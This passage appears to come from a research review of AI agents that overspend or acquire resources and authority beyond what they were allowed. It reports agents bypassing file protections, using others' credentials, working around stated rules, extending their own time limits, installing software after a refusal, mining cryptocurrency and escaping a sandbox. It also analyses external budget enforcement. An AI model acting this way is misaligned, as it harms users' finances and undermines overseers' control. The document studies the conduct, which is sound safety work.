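where $R$ is the task score, $A$ is the total burden of the questions, and $\lambda$ is how much of the score the user would give up to avoid one unit of burden.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score under these caps, but much of that score didn't depend on asking. The last column compares them with agents that couldn't ask anything. On average, a cap was worthwhile for users who would give up more than about two points out of 100 to avoid one unit of burden.

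Models differed widely in how effectively they asked questions. On telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden of questions by only 16%, and telling them to limit spending also works poorly.

Once an agent had used up its questions, the harness blocked any more and the agent continued without the answers. A similar cap could be risky for an agent that spends money, because once it runs out of questions it can't request a larger budget. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues exempted exchanges that company policy required, such as confirming the customer's identity. A developer could also exempt requests for more money or time.

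### Expected rescues and money already spent

The soft budget constraint, an idea from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, suggests why an agent might carry on when it should stop or ask. Kornai described it in his work on state-owned firms in socialist economies. When the state regularly covers a firm's losses, its managers come to expect a rescue, and the budget no longer restrains them. Kornai argued that such firms' demand for materials and investment can grow almost without limit.

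An agent could be in a similar position if it has reason to expect an extension. Suppose partial work is worth four dollars, a finished job is worth ten, and the agent delivers nothing if the harness cuts it off. Going past the limit makes sense if the chance of an extension is above 40%, even when the user meant the limit seriously. On this hypothesis, agents would overspend more where limits are usually extended, and a better cost forecast wouldn't stop them.

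The other idea is escalation of commitment, which the organisational psychologist Barry Staw studied in a 1976 experiment. Business students played an executive who invested in one division of a company, learned how it had performed, and then invested again. They put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves than if someone else had. An agent that has spent most of its budget on one approach might likewise continue with it because of that spending.

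None of the budget experiments above tests either hypothesis. The nearest evidence on Kornai's idea comes from the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained only on task success. Those agents saw a budget in every training run, never faced a consequence for exceeding it, and hardly adjusted their resource use to it. A soft constraint would produce this behavior, but the researchers didn't vary what the agents expected to happen at the limit. A direct test would give all agents the same budget and cutoff, but tell some that users nearly always grant extensions and others that users never do.

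Staw's idea is harder to test, because an agent may also keep going simply because it underestimates the remaining work. Agents kept using a search tool they had judged useless, which might be escalation, but that experiment didn't vary how much they had invested. Researchers could give an agent the same half-finished job with the same remaining cost, and describe the earlier spending as its own in some runs and as another agent's in others. If the agent continues more often when the spending is described as its own, poor estimation can't explain the difference.

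### Whether the agents could have obtained more

The experiments gave their agents very little opportunity to acquire more resources.

| Experiment | What the budget limited | What happened at the limit | Any way to obtain more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Tian and colleagues | Money for tools | The agent could overspend, or software blocked the call, depending on the condition | No |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Tool calls | The run ended | No |
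| Sonthalia and colleagues | Tokens and time | The run ended; in the reruns, exceeding the token budget no longer ended it | No way to enlarge the budget, but the agent had internet access |
| Lamb and colleagues | Steps, tokens or app calls | The agent could overspend | No |
| Cole and colleagues | Time | The run ended | No |
| Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues | Questions to the user | The harness refused further questions | No; the questions were about the user's preferences |

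Overspending in these experiments is an overrun rather than an acquisition. Even in the reruns without a cutoff, the agents could keep going without finding a new account or changing a setting. The rate of overspending therefore doesn't show whether an agent would take a colleague's access key.

*Agent in a Bottle* came closest to an open setting. Its agents could browse the internet through a monitored connection, install software and download models, so an agent short of tokens could in principle have looked for computing power elsewhere. The researchers blocked sites that might leak the answers and checked the runs for signs of cheating, but didn't set out to measure attempts to obtain extra resources. A modified version could measure them by adding a button that requests more tokens and a second access key belonging to someone else. The researchers could then compare how often agents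 with ample and scarce budgets pressed the button, used the key or stopped.

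## Whether obstacles push agents beyond their authority

Agents sometimes exceed their authority when something blocks their work, but how often depends heavily on the obstacle. In one set of experiments, three models bypassed a file's write protection in about 90% of runs but used a colleague's credentials in at most 6%. Agents also exceed their authority when nothing blocks them.

Most of these experiments block the agent with a missing permission. Few involve a shortage of time, computing power or money, and none compares small shortages with large ones. The experiments are good evidence of how agents treat permission, but only indirect evidence of what agents do when a job needs more resources than expected.

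### Overreach on ordinary tasks

Qu and colleagues measured how often coding agents overreach on everyday requests that the agents could complete without crossing any boundary. Each of the 500 scenarios contains traps, such as an old settings file in a folder-tidying task, and a run counts as overeager if the agent triggers at least one.

A trap that even a careful agent would trigger is no use for measuring overreach. The researchers therefore scripted a cautious, a moderate and an aggressive way of doing each task, and compared the sets of traps $T$ that the three scripts triggered. They kept a scenario only if

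$$T_{\text{cautious}} \subseteq T_{\text{moderate}} \subseteq T_{\text{aggressive}} \quad \text{and} \quad T_{\text{cautious}} \neq T_{\text{aggressive}}$$

A bolder script triggers every trap that a more careful one does, and the boldest script triggers at least one trap that the most careful script avoids.

About 7,500 tests covered 15 combinations of four products and six models. Three of the models worked in all four products, and the table shows how many of their runs were overeager.

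| Model | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 27.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.2% | 6.6% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 4.5% | 13.5% | 13.1% | 12.8% |

Sonnet's rate was about 25 times higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to its design, in which the agent asks before continuing. This is plausible, but the products also differ in other ways, including their time limits, and the experiment didn't vary these one at a time. Agents in OpenHands completed 75% of their tasks, slightly more than in the other products, so their low rates didn't come from doing less work. However, the completion figure leaves out runs that timed out.

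The overreach rates are probably somewhat too high. When people reviewed 50 of the runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 that the scoring software had flagged and found none that it had missed. All six false alarms came from one kind of scenario, which produced roughly a fifth of the flagged runs when the researchers repeated the tests in Claude Code and Codex CLI. The rates also don't measure how serious the overreach was. In Claude Code, Sonnet overreached in twice as many runs as GLM-4.6, but it triggered the most serious traps 14 times, compared with 39 for GLM-4.6.

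The repeated tests include results for 24 kinds of scenario. Two of these kinds are close to the subject of unplanned acquisition.

| Kind of scenario | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an obstacle | 0.0% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| Gathering credentials | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.3% | 26.7% |
| All 24 kinds | 2.3% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 12.4% |

The first row is below the average in every product, though it should be the highest if obstacles were the main cause of overreach. The comparison is rough because each kind has only 25 or 30 scenarios, which differ in much more than whether there is an obstacle. But in three of the four products, agents gathered credentials more often than they overreached overall, so a convenient opportunity may lead them to overreach as much as an obstacle does.

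*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up to this benchmark, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs across 20 combinations of product and model. It adapts the scenarios to provoke overreach, so the higher figure doesn't mean that agents overreach on a fifth of ordinary jobs.

### How much clear instructions help

Qu and colleagues' best-known result concerns the wording of the request. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, they gave Claude Code each task twice, changing only whether the request included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the statement raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of the 76 scenarios).

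Those two figures are for GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model. In the same test, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. All three increases are unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the request, the number of files and other features. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the rate was 14.4% with no information about scope, 12.2% with a hint, and about 11.8% with an explicit list of what was out of bounds. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues explain that they picked the pilot scenarios by hand and that these were unusually sensitive to wording. The pilot results were also unstable. When they repeated MiniMax's test without the statement, using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

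Users therefore shouldn't expect a sentence about scope in every request to eliminate overreach. But the pilot does show that agents can overreach simply because nobody told them where the boundary was, since removing that sentence didn't make any task harder or more expensive.

### Blocked in the middle of real work

A capable model may recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave better than usual. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) reduced this problem by starting from 100 recorded sessions in which people had used Claude Code on public software projects. They cut each session off partway through. A second model, the auditor, then played the user and made up the results of the agent's commands, while the model under test continued the job for up to three more exchanges.

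They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 900 audits across three situations. They later repeated one situation with an added rule.

| Situation | What counts as overreach | Overreach per 100 audits, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has to submit its work, but the service rejects its credentials; a colleague's are in a nearby file | Using the colleague's credentials | 1 to 6 |
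| The agent has to edit a file that turns out to be read-only | Getting round the protection | 87 to 94 |
| The same, with a written rule against changing read-only files | Getting round the protection | 0, 0 and 13 |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files | 6 to 31 |

The continuations seem to have been realistic. When another model compared them with other real sessions, it picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time in the same comparison. In five of the 900 audits, the agent raised the possibility that it was in a test.

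In the first situation, the agent has a clear choice between reporting the problem and using someone else's access. The situation's title mentions deadline pressure, but its instructions contain no deadline, and Lim and Neo told the auditor not to apply pressure. The results therefore can't show how agents behave when short of time.

The low rates for using a colleague's credentials may understate how often agents would use credentials they found, because in several of these audits the agent never came across them. If half of the agents found them, for example, the rate among those agents would be 2% to 12%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest rate, but a difference between one and six audits in a hundred could be due to chance.

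The agents overreached far more with the read-only file. They tended to describe the error as a fault to repair, and one Kimi K3 run tried six ways to get past it. In the other situation, the agents often noted that the credentials belonged to another account, though it wasn't always clear that they understood this to mean another person. Agents may try to repair what looks like a technical fault, but see a reason to stop when getting past an obstacle requires somebody else's name or property. Lim and Neo's results fit this explanation, but the two situations differ in too many ways to confirm it.

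The written rule distinguishes agents that misunderstood what they were allowed to do from agents that disregard it. Once the rule was there, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection, as the permissive-reading explanation predicts for agents that had assumed they were allowed to. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 audits. In one, it acknowledged that the rule was a "hard constraint" and concluded that it needed to work around the rule. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, had already reported that the model can be excessively proactive, and suspects that training on long tasks is responsible.

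In the last situation, the user only asked how something worked or why it was slow, and the agent met no obstacle. Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of 100 audits. A reviewer was inclined to excuse some of these changes because they affected only comments or documentation. But each of the three models overreached at least as often here as any of them did with the colleague's credentials. Agents can therefore overreach without meeting an obstacle, and meeting one isn't enough to make overreach common.

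### Acting after reading that it isn't allowed

An agent that misreads its authority poses a different problem from one that understands the limit and ignores it. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy or a message from the owner, which permits an action in one version and forbids it in the other. This let the researchers count how often an agent read the prohibition and acted anyway.

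Gemma-4 did so in 13% of runs, gpt-oss in 5%, Muse in 3% and Qwen3.8 in 2%. These openly available models have about 20 to 30 billion parameters, and the strongest agents may behave differently. The rates combine many kinds of tasks, from exporting data to granting access, so they don't measure how often agents do so after running out of permitted options.

At least one of the tasks involves money. The user wants a company's monthly cloud bill cut from $8,240 to below $5,000. The agent could meet the target by switching off one group of machines that costs $3,400, but another team has reserved them and the record prohibits anyone from stopping them. In one published run, Gemma-4 stopped them anyway. It then took the command's success as a sign that the restriction "might have been a suggestion or a soft limit".

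This task still isn't a case of acquisition, because the agent has to cut spending and oversteps by taking something away from another team. The problem is also the same size, $3,240, in both runs that Fayyazi and colleagues print.

On a separate set of airline customer-service tasks, models knowingly broke rules less often. Three of these models went ahead with a forbidden action in only 1 of the 95 cases where the system had shown them it was forbidden. Yet gpt-oss broke the airline's policy in 20% to 35% of its runs, depending on the condition. Most of that overreach came from failing to check, and gpt-oss had never looked up two thirds of the bookings it wrongly cancelled.

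### OpenAI's more persistent model

The experiments so far rely on situations that researchers designed, but for its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used recorded coding sessions from its own staff. It cut the sessions at fixed points and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, write the next turn. Another model simulated the results of their commands. An automated monitor then read each model's reasoning and rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

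OpenAI focused on level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval or switching off monitoring. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low and never saw Sol reach level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

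OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible, along with overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions. OpenAI staff mostly run the model at the highest levels of reasoning effort, where it is more persistent than GPT-5.5, and instructions that stress persistence can make the problem worse. Obstacles could plausibly contribute, because a persistent model keeps trying after a refusal and will eventually consider routes that the user didn't allow. But OpenAI didn't compare blocked sessions with unblocked ones, so its figures don't show how much of the increase came from obstacles.

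The comparison has other limits. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's sessions differ from outside use. In one of the three cases it describes in detail, an agent used credentials to keep a job running, which is an acquisition and not just an unwanted change.

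The problem continued in later models. Fayyazi and colleagues report that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in 2026, partly because the model didn't stay well enough within its "scope and authorization".

### From a missing permission to a shortage

These results plausibly also apply to agents that run short of time or money. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) groups scarce resources with other sources of pressure, including obstructive environments and demanding users. On its account, they all leave the agent fewer permitted ways to finish and make failure worse. An agent that can't afford the authorised option is then in much the same position as one whose credentials don't work.

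However, agents may respond differently to a shortfall than to a rejected credential. A rejected credential produces an error message that the agent can't miss, whereas a shortfall usually produces none, and agents tend to recognise shortfalls late, if at all. They may therefore never face the choice that Lim and Neo gave their agents.

Shortages, unlike locked files, can also be partial. An agent with 90% of the money it needs can often process fewer records or use a cheaper method. We expect fewer unauthorised acts when such compromises are available, though nobody has measured this.

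The form of the limit may also matter. If a cloud service reports a used-up quota as an ordinary error, an agent might treat it like the read-only file and try to repair it. If the only extra money clearly belongs to another team, the agent might treat it more like a colleague's credentials. The rates in those two situations differ so widely that neither reliably predicts how agents will respond to a budget limit.

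A few experiments come closer to testing a shortage directly. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a design that switches pressure on or off while the agent's authority stays fixed. The pressure can be an approaching release, tight storage limits or a service that is about to miss its targets. The design also separately varies whether the agent can still see the rules and whether an unsafe option is available. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), the pressure comes from a manager who is unhappy with how many people the agent has reached. The manager's messages increase from none to six over a simulated working day, and one demands a serious number by the end of the day. The manager never gives permission to break a rule, and if the agent asks for clarification, it gets an evasive reply.

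| Study | Shortage of time, computing power or money | Does its size vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | None of the 24 kinds of scenario is about one | No |
| Lim and Neo | None; a deadline appears only in one title | No |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | A cloud bill that is too high | Not in the published runs |
| OpenAI | Ordinary coding sessions, not sorted by shortage | No |
| *The Missing Boundary* | A release date or a storage limit, among others | No, it is either present or absent |
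| *Intent Drift at SME Scale* | An end-of-day demand | The number of messages varies, not the time needed |

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use a related task about a cloud service that is running out of budget, but its main comparisons don't vary the size of the shortage.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) found that pressure in general had a modest effect on overreach. The study tested systems in which one model writes notes and another acts on them, and added pressure that didn't change what anyone was authorised to do. In finance tasks, unauthorised actions rose from 323 to 429 out of 1,792 (18.0% to 23.9%), and most of the increase came from a DeepSeek model. In procurement and cybersecurity, the rate hardly changed.

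The pressure had a larger effect on authorised requests, which the agents became 16 to 26 percentage points less likely to carry out, depending on the field. Some agents may have refused or passed the request to someone else, and others may have done something different from what was asked. Pressure can therefore make an agent less useful without making it much more likely to overreach, and a study that counted only violations would miss this.

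### Measuring the effect of a shortage

A direct test would go beyond comparing ample resources with scarce ones, and vary how far the budget falls short. If $U$ is an unauthorised acquisition and $s$ is the shortfall as a share of the cost of finishing, the effect of the shortfall is

$$\Delta(s) = P(U \mid s) - P(U \mid 0)$$

An experiment that switches the shortage on or off gives one value of $\Delta$. Testing several shortage sizes, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, would show whether agents take more as the gap grows or react the same way to any shortage.

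The baseline $P(U \mid 0)$ may not be zero, since agents changed files without being asked and gathered credentials on ordinary tasks.

Such a test would have to be large because these acts are rare. Suppose that agents with ample money use a colleague's credentials in 3% of runs and that a shortage doubles this to 6%. Researchers would need about 750 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Lim and Neo ran 100 per model in each situation, which was enough to show how often agents bypass a locked file but probably too few to detect a doubling of something this rare.

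## Incidents in which agents obtained extra resources

Agents have obtained rented machines, credentials and new software that nobody planned to give them. These incidents are good evidence that unplanned acquisition happens, but weak evidence that misestimation causes it. Only one of the cases below clearly began with an agent running short of resources, and none includes a recorded forecast by the agent that later proved too low.

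### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise the routing methods used on the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that an account calling itself a "friendly AI agent" tried to join on 9 May 2026, asking the administrators to register it so that it could index the network. Its user had set a deadline of the following week, when the agent's key to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would expire.

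The agent then proposed to scan the network from five large AWS machines with 48 virtual processors each. According to InfoQ, the machines were meant to keep the scan running at 20 gigabits per second even if one failed. About a day later, the operator noticed charges of $6,531.30 on a payment card and stopped the agent. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have run the scan.

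The agent misestimated by planning too big. It rented the machines before the network had admitted it, so it can't have discovered halfway through a scan that it needed more. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), while the agent waited, it told the administrators that the machines were "already provisioned and standing by" and using up credits every hour. It used this spending as a reason for them to hurry, when it could have released the machines and rented them again later.

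In another sense the five machines were far too few. The agent proposed to scan a block of $2^{120}$ addresses every hour. At 100 gigabits per second, the machines' combined speed in the proposal, they could have sent roughly 150 million small probes per second. A full scan would have taken

$$\frac{2^{120}}{1.5 \times 10^{8}} \approx 9 \times 10^{27} \text{ seconds},$$

or nearly 300 billion billion years. A practical scan would cover only addresses known to be in use, and a small server can manage that. The agent had rented too much for any scan that could work and too little for the one it described.

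The five machines also account for little of the bill. Machines of this type rent for roughly two to three dollars an hour, so five would have cost $240 to $360 for the day. The operator blamed repeated deployments of the same template, a file that lists the equipment to rent. Each deployment duplicated the machines and the services around them. One member of the network later spoke of 30 servers, but even those would have cost at most about $2,200, so the rest must have come from other services, network traffic or further copies. If the agent redeployed the template because it thought an earlier attempt had failed, it rented most of its machines by accident.

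Members of the network may have added to the cost. Once they decided that the agent's intentions were bad, they tried to waste its tokens and its operator's AWS money. They gave it calculations to do and asked it to build a procedure for opting out of the scan.

It is unclear whether the operator approved the machines. InfoQ reports that the operator gave the agent a key with full access to the AWS account. Providing that key for a network scan arguably implied permission to rent a machine, but it is hard to read that permission as covering dozens. After stopping the agent, the operator asked the administrators to accept its proposal and promised to start a smaller agent with a restricted key. The operator therefore seems to have objected more to the cost than to the scan.

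The evidence is also weaker than the exact figures make it seem. Kelly, writing for a company that sells controls for agents, points out that outsiders can't check the original messages and that the story depends entirely on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements. The operator first reported the bill in an email asking for cryptocurrency donations, and so had a reason to exaggerate it. On the first day, one member of the network had already suspected a scam and thought the request didn't read like an agent's work.

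### A longer time limit

*The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) describes a system that comes closer to the full chain from resource misestimation to unplanned acquisition. The system used language models to propose ideas in machine learning, program and run experiments, and write papers about the results. The researchers limited how long each experiment could run. When an experiment failed or ran out of time, the harness returned the error to the model, which could change the code and try again up to four times.

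In some cases, after experiments had run over the time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, which it was authorised to do. The agent was trying to obtain more time in response to a real shortfall. The harness reported the shortfall, so the agent didn't have to detect it.

The only step this case doesn't show is the misestimate itself. A low forecast would explain why the run took too long, but the system may never have estimated how long its experiments would take. If so, it ran short of time because it didn't plan, and the ability to forecast more accurately would have helped only if something had made it forecast. The researchers also don't report how often the system tried to extend the limit, so we can't tell from this case how often a shortfall leads to this response.

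The case can also be explained without a desire for more resources. Programmers often fix a time-out by raising the limit, and a model that has learned from their code could do the same regardless of who set the limit or why. Lim and Neo's agents similarly treated a read-only file as a fault to repair. The AI Scientist's habit of repairing things was useful in one set of experiments. The researchers had forgotten to create a folder for the results, and the AI Scientist found and corrected the mistake in every run that produced a paper.

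In two other runs, the same system used far more resources than expected, with no sign that it was short of any. In one, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person intervened. In the other, it saved a copy of its model after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Both look like programming errors. The second is an overrun, because the system already had access to the storage, and estimating the size of the saved files beforehand would probably have prevented it.

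These models were much weaker than today's, and the researchers had placed few restrictions on the code they ran. An agent in a current harness may be unable to change its own time limit, but the same sequence could happen with any limit that an agent sees as part of the program it is repairing.

### Acquisition without a shortfall

An agent can go from one acquisition to a larger one without running out of any resource, as an incident at a university laboratory shows. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs the incident from system logs. The laboratory used six agents. The main one, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing a tool for software developers immediately. An oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the security risks, and the lead researcher agreed to wait. The oversight agent then told the main agent to stand down,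 and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool, asked for insights and then said "continué". The researcher, who is bilingual, meant "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval" and started installing it without waiting for a reply.

The installation failed repeatedly, and after each failure the agent tried something that needed wider access. It installed 107 unrequested components, overwrote the list of its own skills and installed a system-wide package. It then tried to run a command that required administrator rights, which the system blocked. The researcher noticed and told it to stop about twelve minutes after the conversation began. Cuadros and Maiga think further steps would probably have given the agent access to email, calendars and cloud services for the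 first time.

The agent had no reported shortage of time, money or computing power. It didn't need the tool to complete an assigned job, so it had no estimate of required resources to get wrong. The obstacles affected its behaviour only after it had decided to install something it had been told to leave alone. A permissive reading of "continué" explains part of the behaviour, but the user had already refused, and the agent had acknowledged the refusal.

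The agent's standing instructions were to ask about anything uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking. Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the forwarded thread made the second instruction more prominent, but they don't claim that one case shows this. The same agent had worked for about two weeks with equivalent access and no similar incident on record. This suggests that access alone was not enough to cause the incident, though two weeks is a short time.

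The other case comes from the training of ROME, an agent model developed at Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic occurred while the agent was running code. They concluded that the agent had diverted graphics processors to mining, although this was neither requested nor needed for any task.

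Mining turns computing power into money, which is useful for almost any goal, so this case looks more like general resource-seeking than the others do. It is still an imperfect example. The agent already had access to the processors, so using them for mining was overreach, and only the cryptocurrency would count as an acquisition. The agent also had little opportunity to spend anything it earned, because a training episode ends after a set task. The developers describe the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools, but the timing of network traffic can't establish what the agent was trying to achieve. A better estimate of the resources needed for the assigned task would not have prevented the mining, which was never part of that task.

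An agent's work can also run far over budget without any reported acquisition of extra resources. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a job in which Amazon used Claude to match author records with products in its shop. The job cost $1.8 million, 860% over budget. If that was the whole cost, the budget was about $190,000. Amazon took five months to notice, and the project failed. Claude could keep working after the budget was spent, so it had no need to look for more money.

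The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Was a forecast too low? | Did a shortfall come first? | What did the agent obtain or try to obtain? | Was it authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 | No, the plan was too large for any workable scan | No | Five machines, then duplicates | Unclear |
| The AI Scientist | No forecast on record | Yes, of time | A longer time limit | No |
| University laboratory | No forecast involved | No | Software and wider access | No, after an explicit refusal |
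| ROME | No forecast involved | None reported | Cryptocurrency, using processors it could already reach | No |
| Amazon | Yes, the company's budget | No, because spending continued | Nothing reported | The spending went over budget |

In each of the first four cases, the agent could run commands or use an account that made the acquisition possible, or at least worth attempting. An agent that wants another machine but cannot rent one rarely leads to a reported incident, so these cases don't show that access matters more than the other links.

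### Counting the incidents in METR's catalogue

A larger collection might show how often a shortfall comes first. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, has published 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws them from several sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
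| Anthropic's published safety reports | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope and how much it did to deceive people. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists acquiring or using resources not meant for the agent as one example of knowingly exceeding scope. But the same score also covers escapes from restricted environments, and it doesn't record whether the agent was short of resources. The scores therefore don't show how many of the 44 incidents involved computing power, money or credentials, or how many followed a shortage of resources.

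Researchers would have to classify the individual incident descriptions in the appendix to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* to get those numbers. This would be difficult for many incidents because, as METR warns, public accounts often contain very limited information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly notes that companies contribute to incident databases voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. That reasoning is often the best place to look for a remark that time or money was running out.

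The catalogue also leaves out many of the cases most relevant to misestimation, because METR includes only incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention. This excludes an agent that has a key for renting machines and rents five because it believes the job needs them, as well as an agent that overspends because it never noticed the cost.

More broadly, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took overreaching or deceptive actions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. These findings fit agents that take resources for their current task better than agents that accumulate resources for later use. A hard task is more likely to need more resources than expected, but it can also be hard in ways that no extra time or money would solve, so the findings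 don't show that shortages caused this behavior.

### Why the catalogue can't give a rate

A rate needs the number of runs in which nothing happened as well as the number in which something did. Suppose agents complete $N$ runs, a share $q$ of them contain an incident, and each incident has a chance $d$ of being noticed, reported and included. The expected number in the catalogue is

$$K = N\,q\,d$$

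METR's catalogue lists 44 incidents ($K$), but the rate can't be calculated without the number of runs ($N$) and the fraction of incidents that the catalogue includes ($d$). If there were a million runs and the catalogue includes every incident, the rate is 0.0044%. If it includes only one in a thousand incidents from the same number of runs, the rate is 4.4%.

METR's selection makes $d$ differ between sources. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, but it included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Almost half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's reports, which may be only because Anthropic describes its incidents in more detail than other companies do. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

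Uneven detection can distort how common each cause appears, as well as the total. If 100 out of 1,000 acquisitions followed a shortfall, and those 100 tended to produce large bills, 20% of them might reach the catalogue, compared with 2% of the rest. The catalogue would then contain 20 cases with a shortfall and 18 without. A reader would conclude that more than half of all acquisitions followed a shortfall, when only 10% did.

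Even a complete catalogue wouldn't establish that shortfalls make acquisition more likely. If $A$ is an acquisition and $S$ a shortfall, the increase in risk is

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(A \mid \text{no } S)} = \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(\text{no } S \mid A)} \times \frac{P(\text{no } S)}{P(S)}$$

The first fraction on the right could come from the catalogue, but the second has to come from ordinary runs. If 30% of acquisitions followed a shortfall and 30% of all runs had one, the ratio would be 1, and shortfalls would make no difference. If only 5% of all runs had one, the ratio would be about 8. Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know how many runs of each kind they started. Lim and Neo could therefore measure how often agents used a colleague's credentials.

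Detailed investigations can still reveal how a particular acquisition happened. In 2026, an OpenAI model left a restricted research environment and used stolen credentials to reach the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies the incident as unauthorised resource acquisition. METR agreed to briefly review specific questions about the incident and has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants these to establish which models were involved, what conditions they worked under and which safeguards were active.

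To test for misestimation, investigators would also need any forecast of resource use made before the run, the allotment, and the amount left when the agent first sought extra resources. A harness that counts usage already has the last two, but someone has to ask for the forecast and save it before work begins.

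## Limits enforced outside the agent

Software outside an agent can keep it within a budget whether it would have overspent because of a bad forecast, a permissive reading of its instructions, or any other reason. To do this, the software must check each action before money is committed and cover every way the agent can spend. Most limits that cloud providers offer take effect after that point or cover only some services. Even a complete spending limit doesn't stop an agent from gaining too much access, because a powerful credential can be free.

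### From an instruction to a refusal

The weakest limit is an instruction in the prompt, which works only if the agent follows it. An alert notifies someone when spending passes a threshold, but the agent carries on until that person intervenes. The harness can also compare usage with the limit after each step and end the run if the agent has gone over, which doesn't require a person. The strongest limit is a cap that blocks an action before it commits any money. In the tool-buying experiment described earlier, GPT-4.1 mini overspent in a third of its tasks when it was only shown the prices, and never when software blocked the calls it couldn't afford.

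A check between steps can overshoot, as Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, explains. GateTruth is a set of chip-design tasks, and in eight of them an agent has to improve an existing design within a budget of tokens, time and tool calls. The harness checks the budget before each call to the model and after each tool finishes, but it never interrupts a call or a tool that is already running. Bhadra calls this "cooperative rather than preemptive". If $B$ is the budget and no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, the agent's final spending can reach almost

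$$B + c_{\max}$$

If a budget check counts only money already spent, an agent that has spent $9.90 of a $10 budget can take another step. If that step starts a program that costs $40, the agent's total spending reaches $49.90. When $n$ agents share the budget, all of them may be partway through a step when it runs out, so the overshoot can approach $n \times c_{\max}$, where $c_{\max}$ is the maximum cost of one step.

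Overshoots in GateTruth were probably small, because the agents could only read files, overwrite one design file and run a fixed set of checks. An agent with a cloud account can spend far more in a single step. The harness also capped total spending on the experiments at $300, but they cost $51.08, so the cap never took effect. The harness was supposed to keep agents from reading the tests that would judge their work, but Bhadra later found that this restriction hadn't worked during the published runs. Developers therefore have to test a limit written in code before they rely on it.

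### Reserving money in advance

A cap that refuses unaffordable actions has to count money the agent has committed but not yet paid. The harness approves an action $a$ only if

$$S + R + m(a) \le B$$

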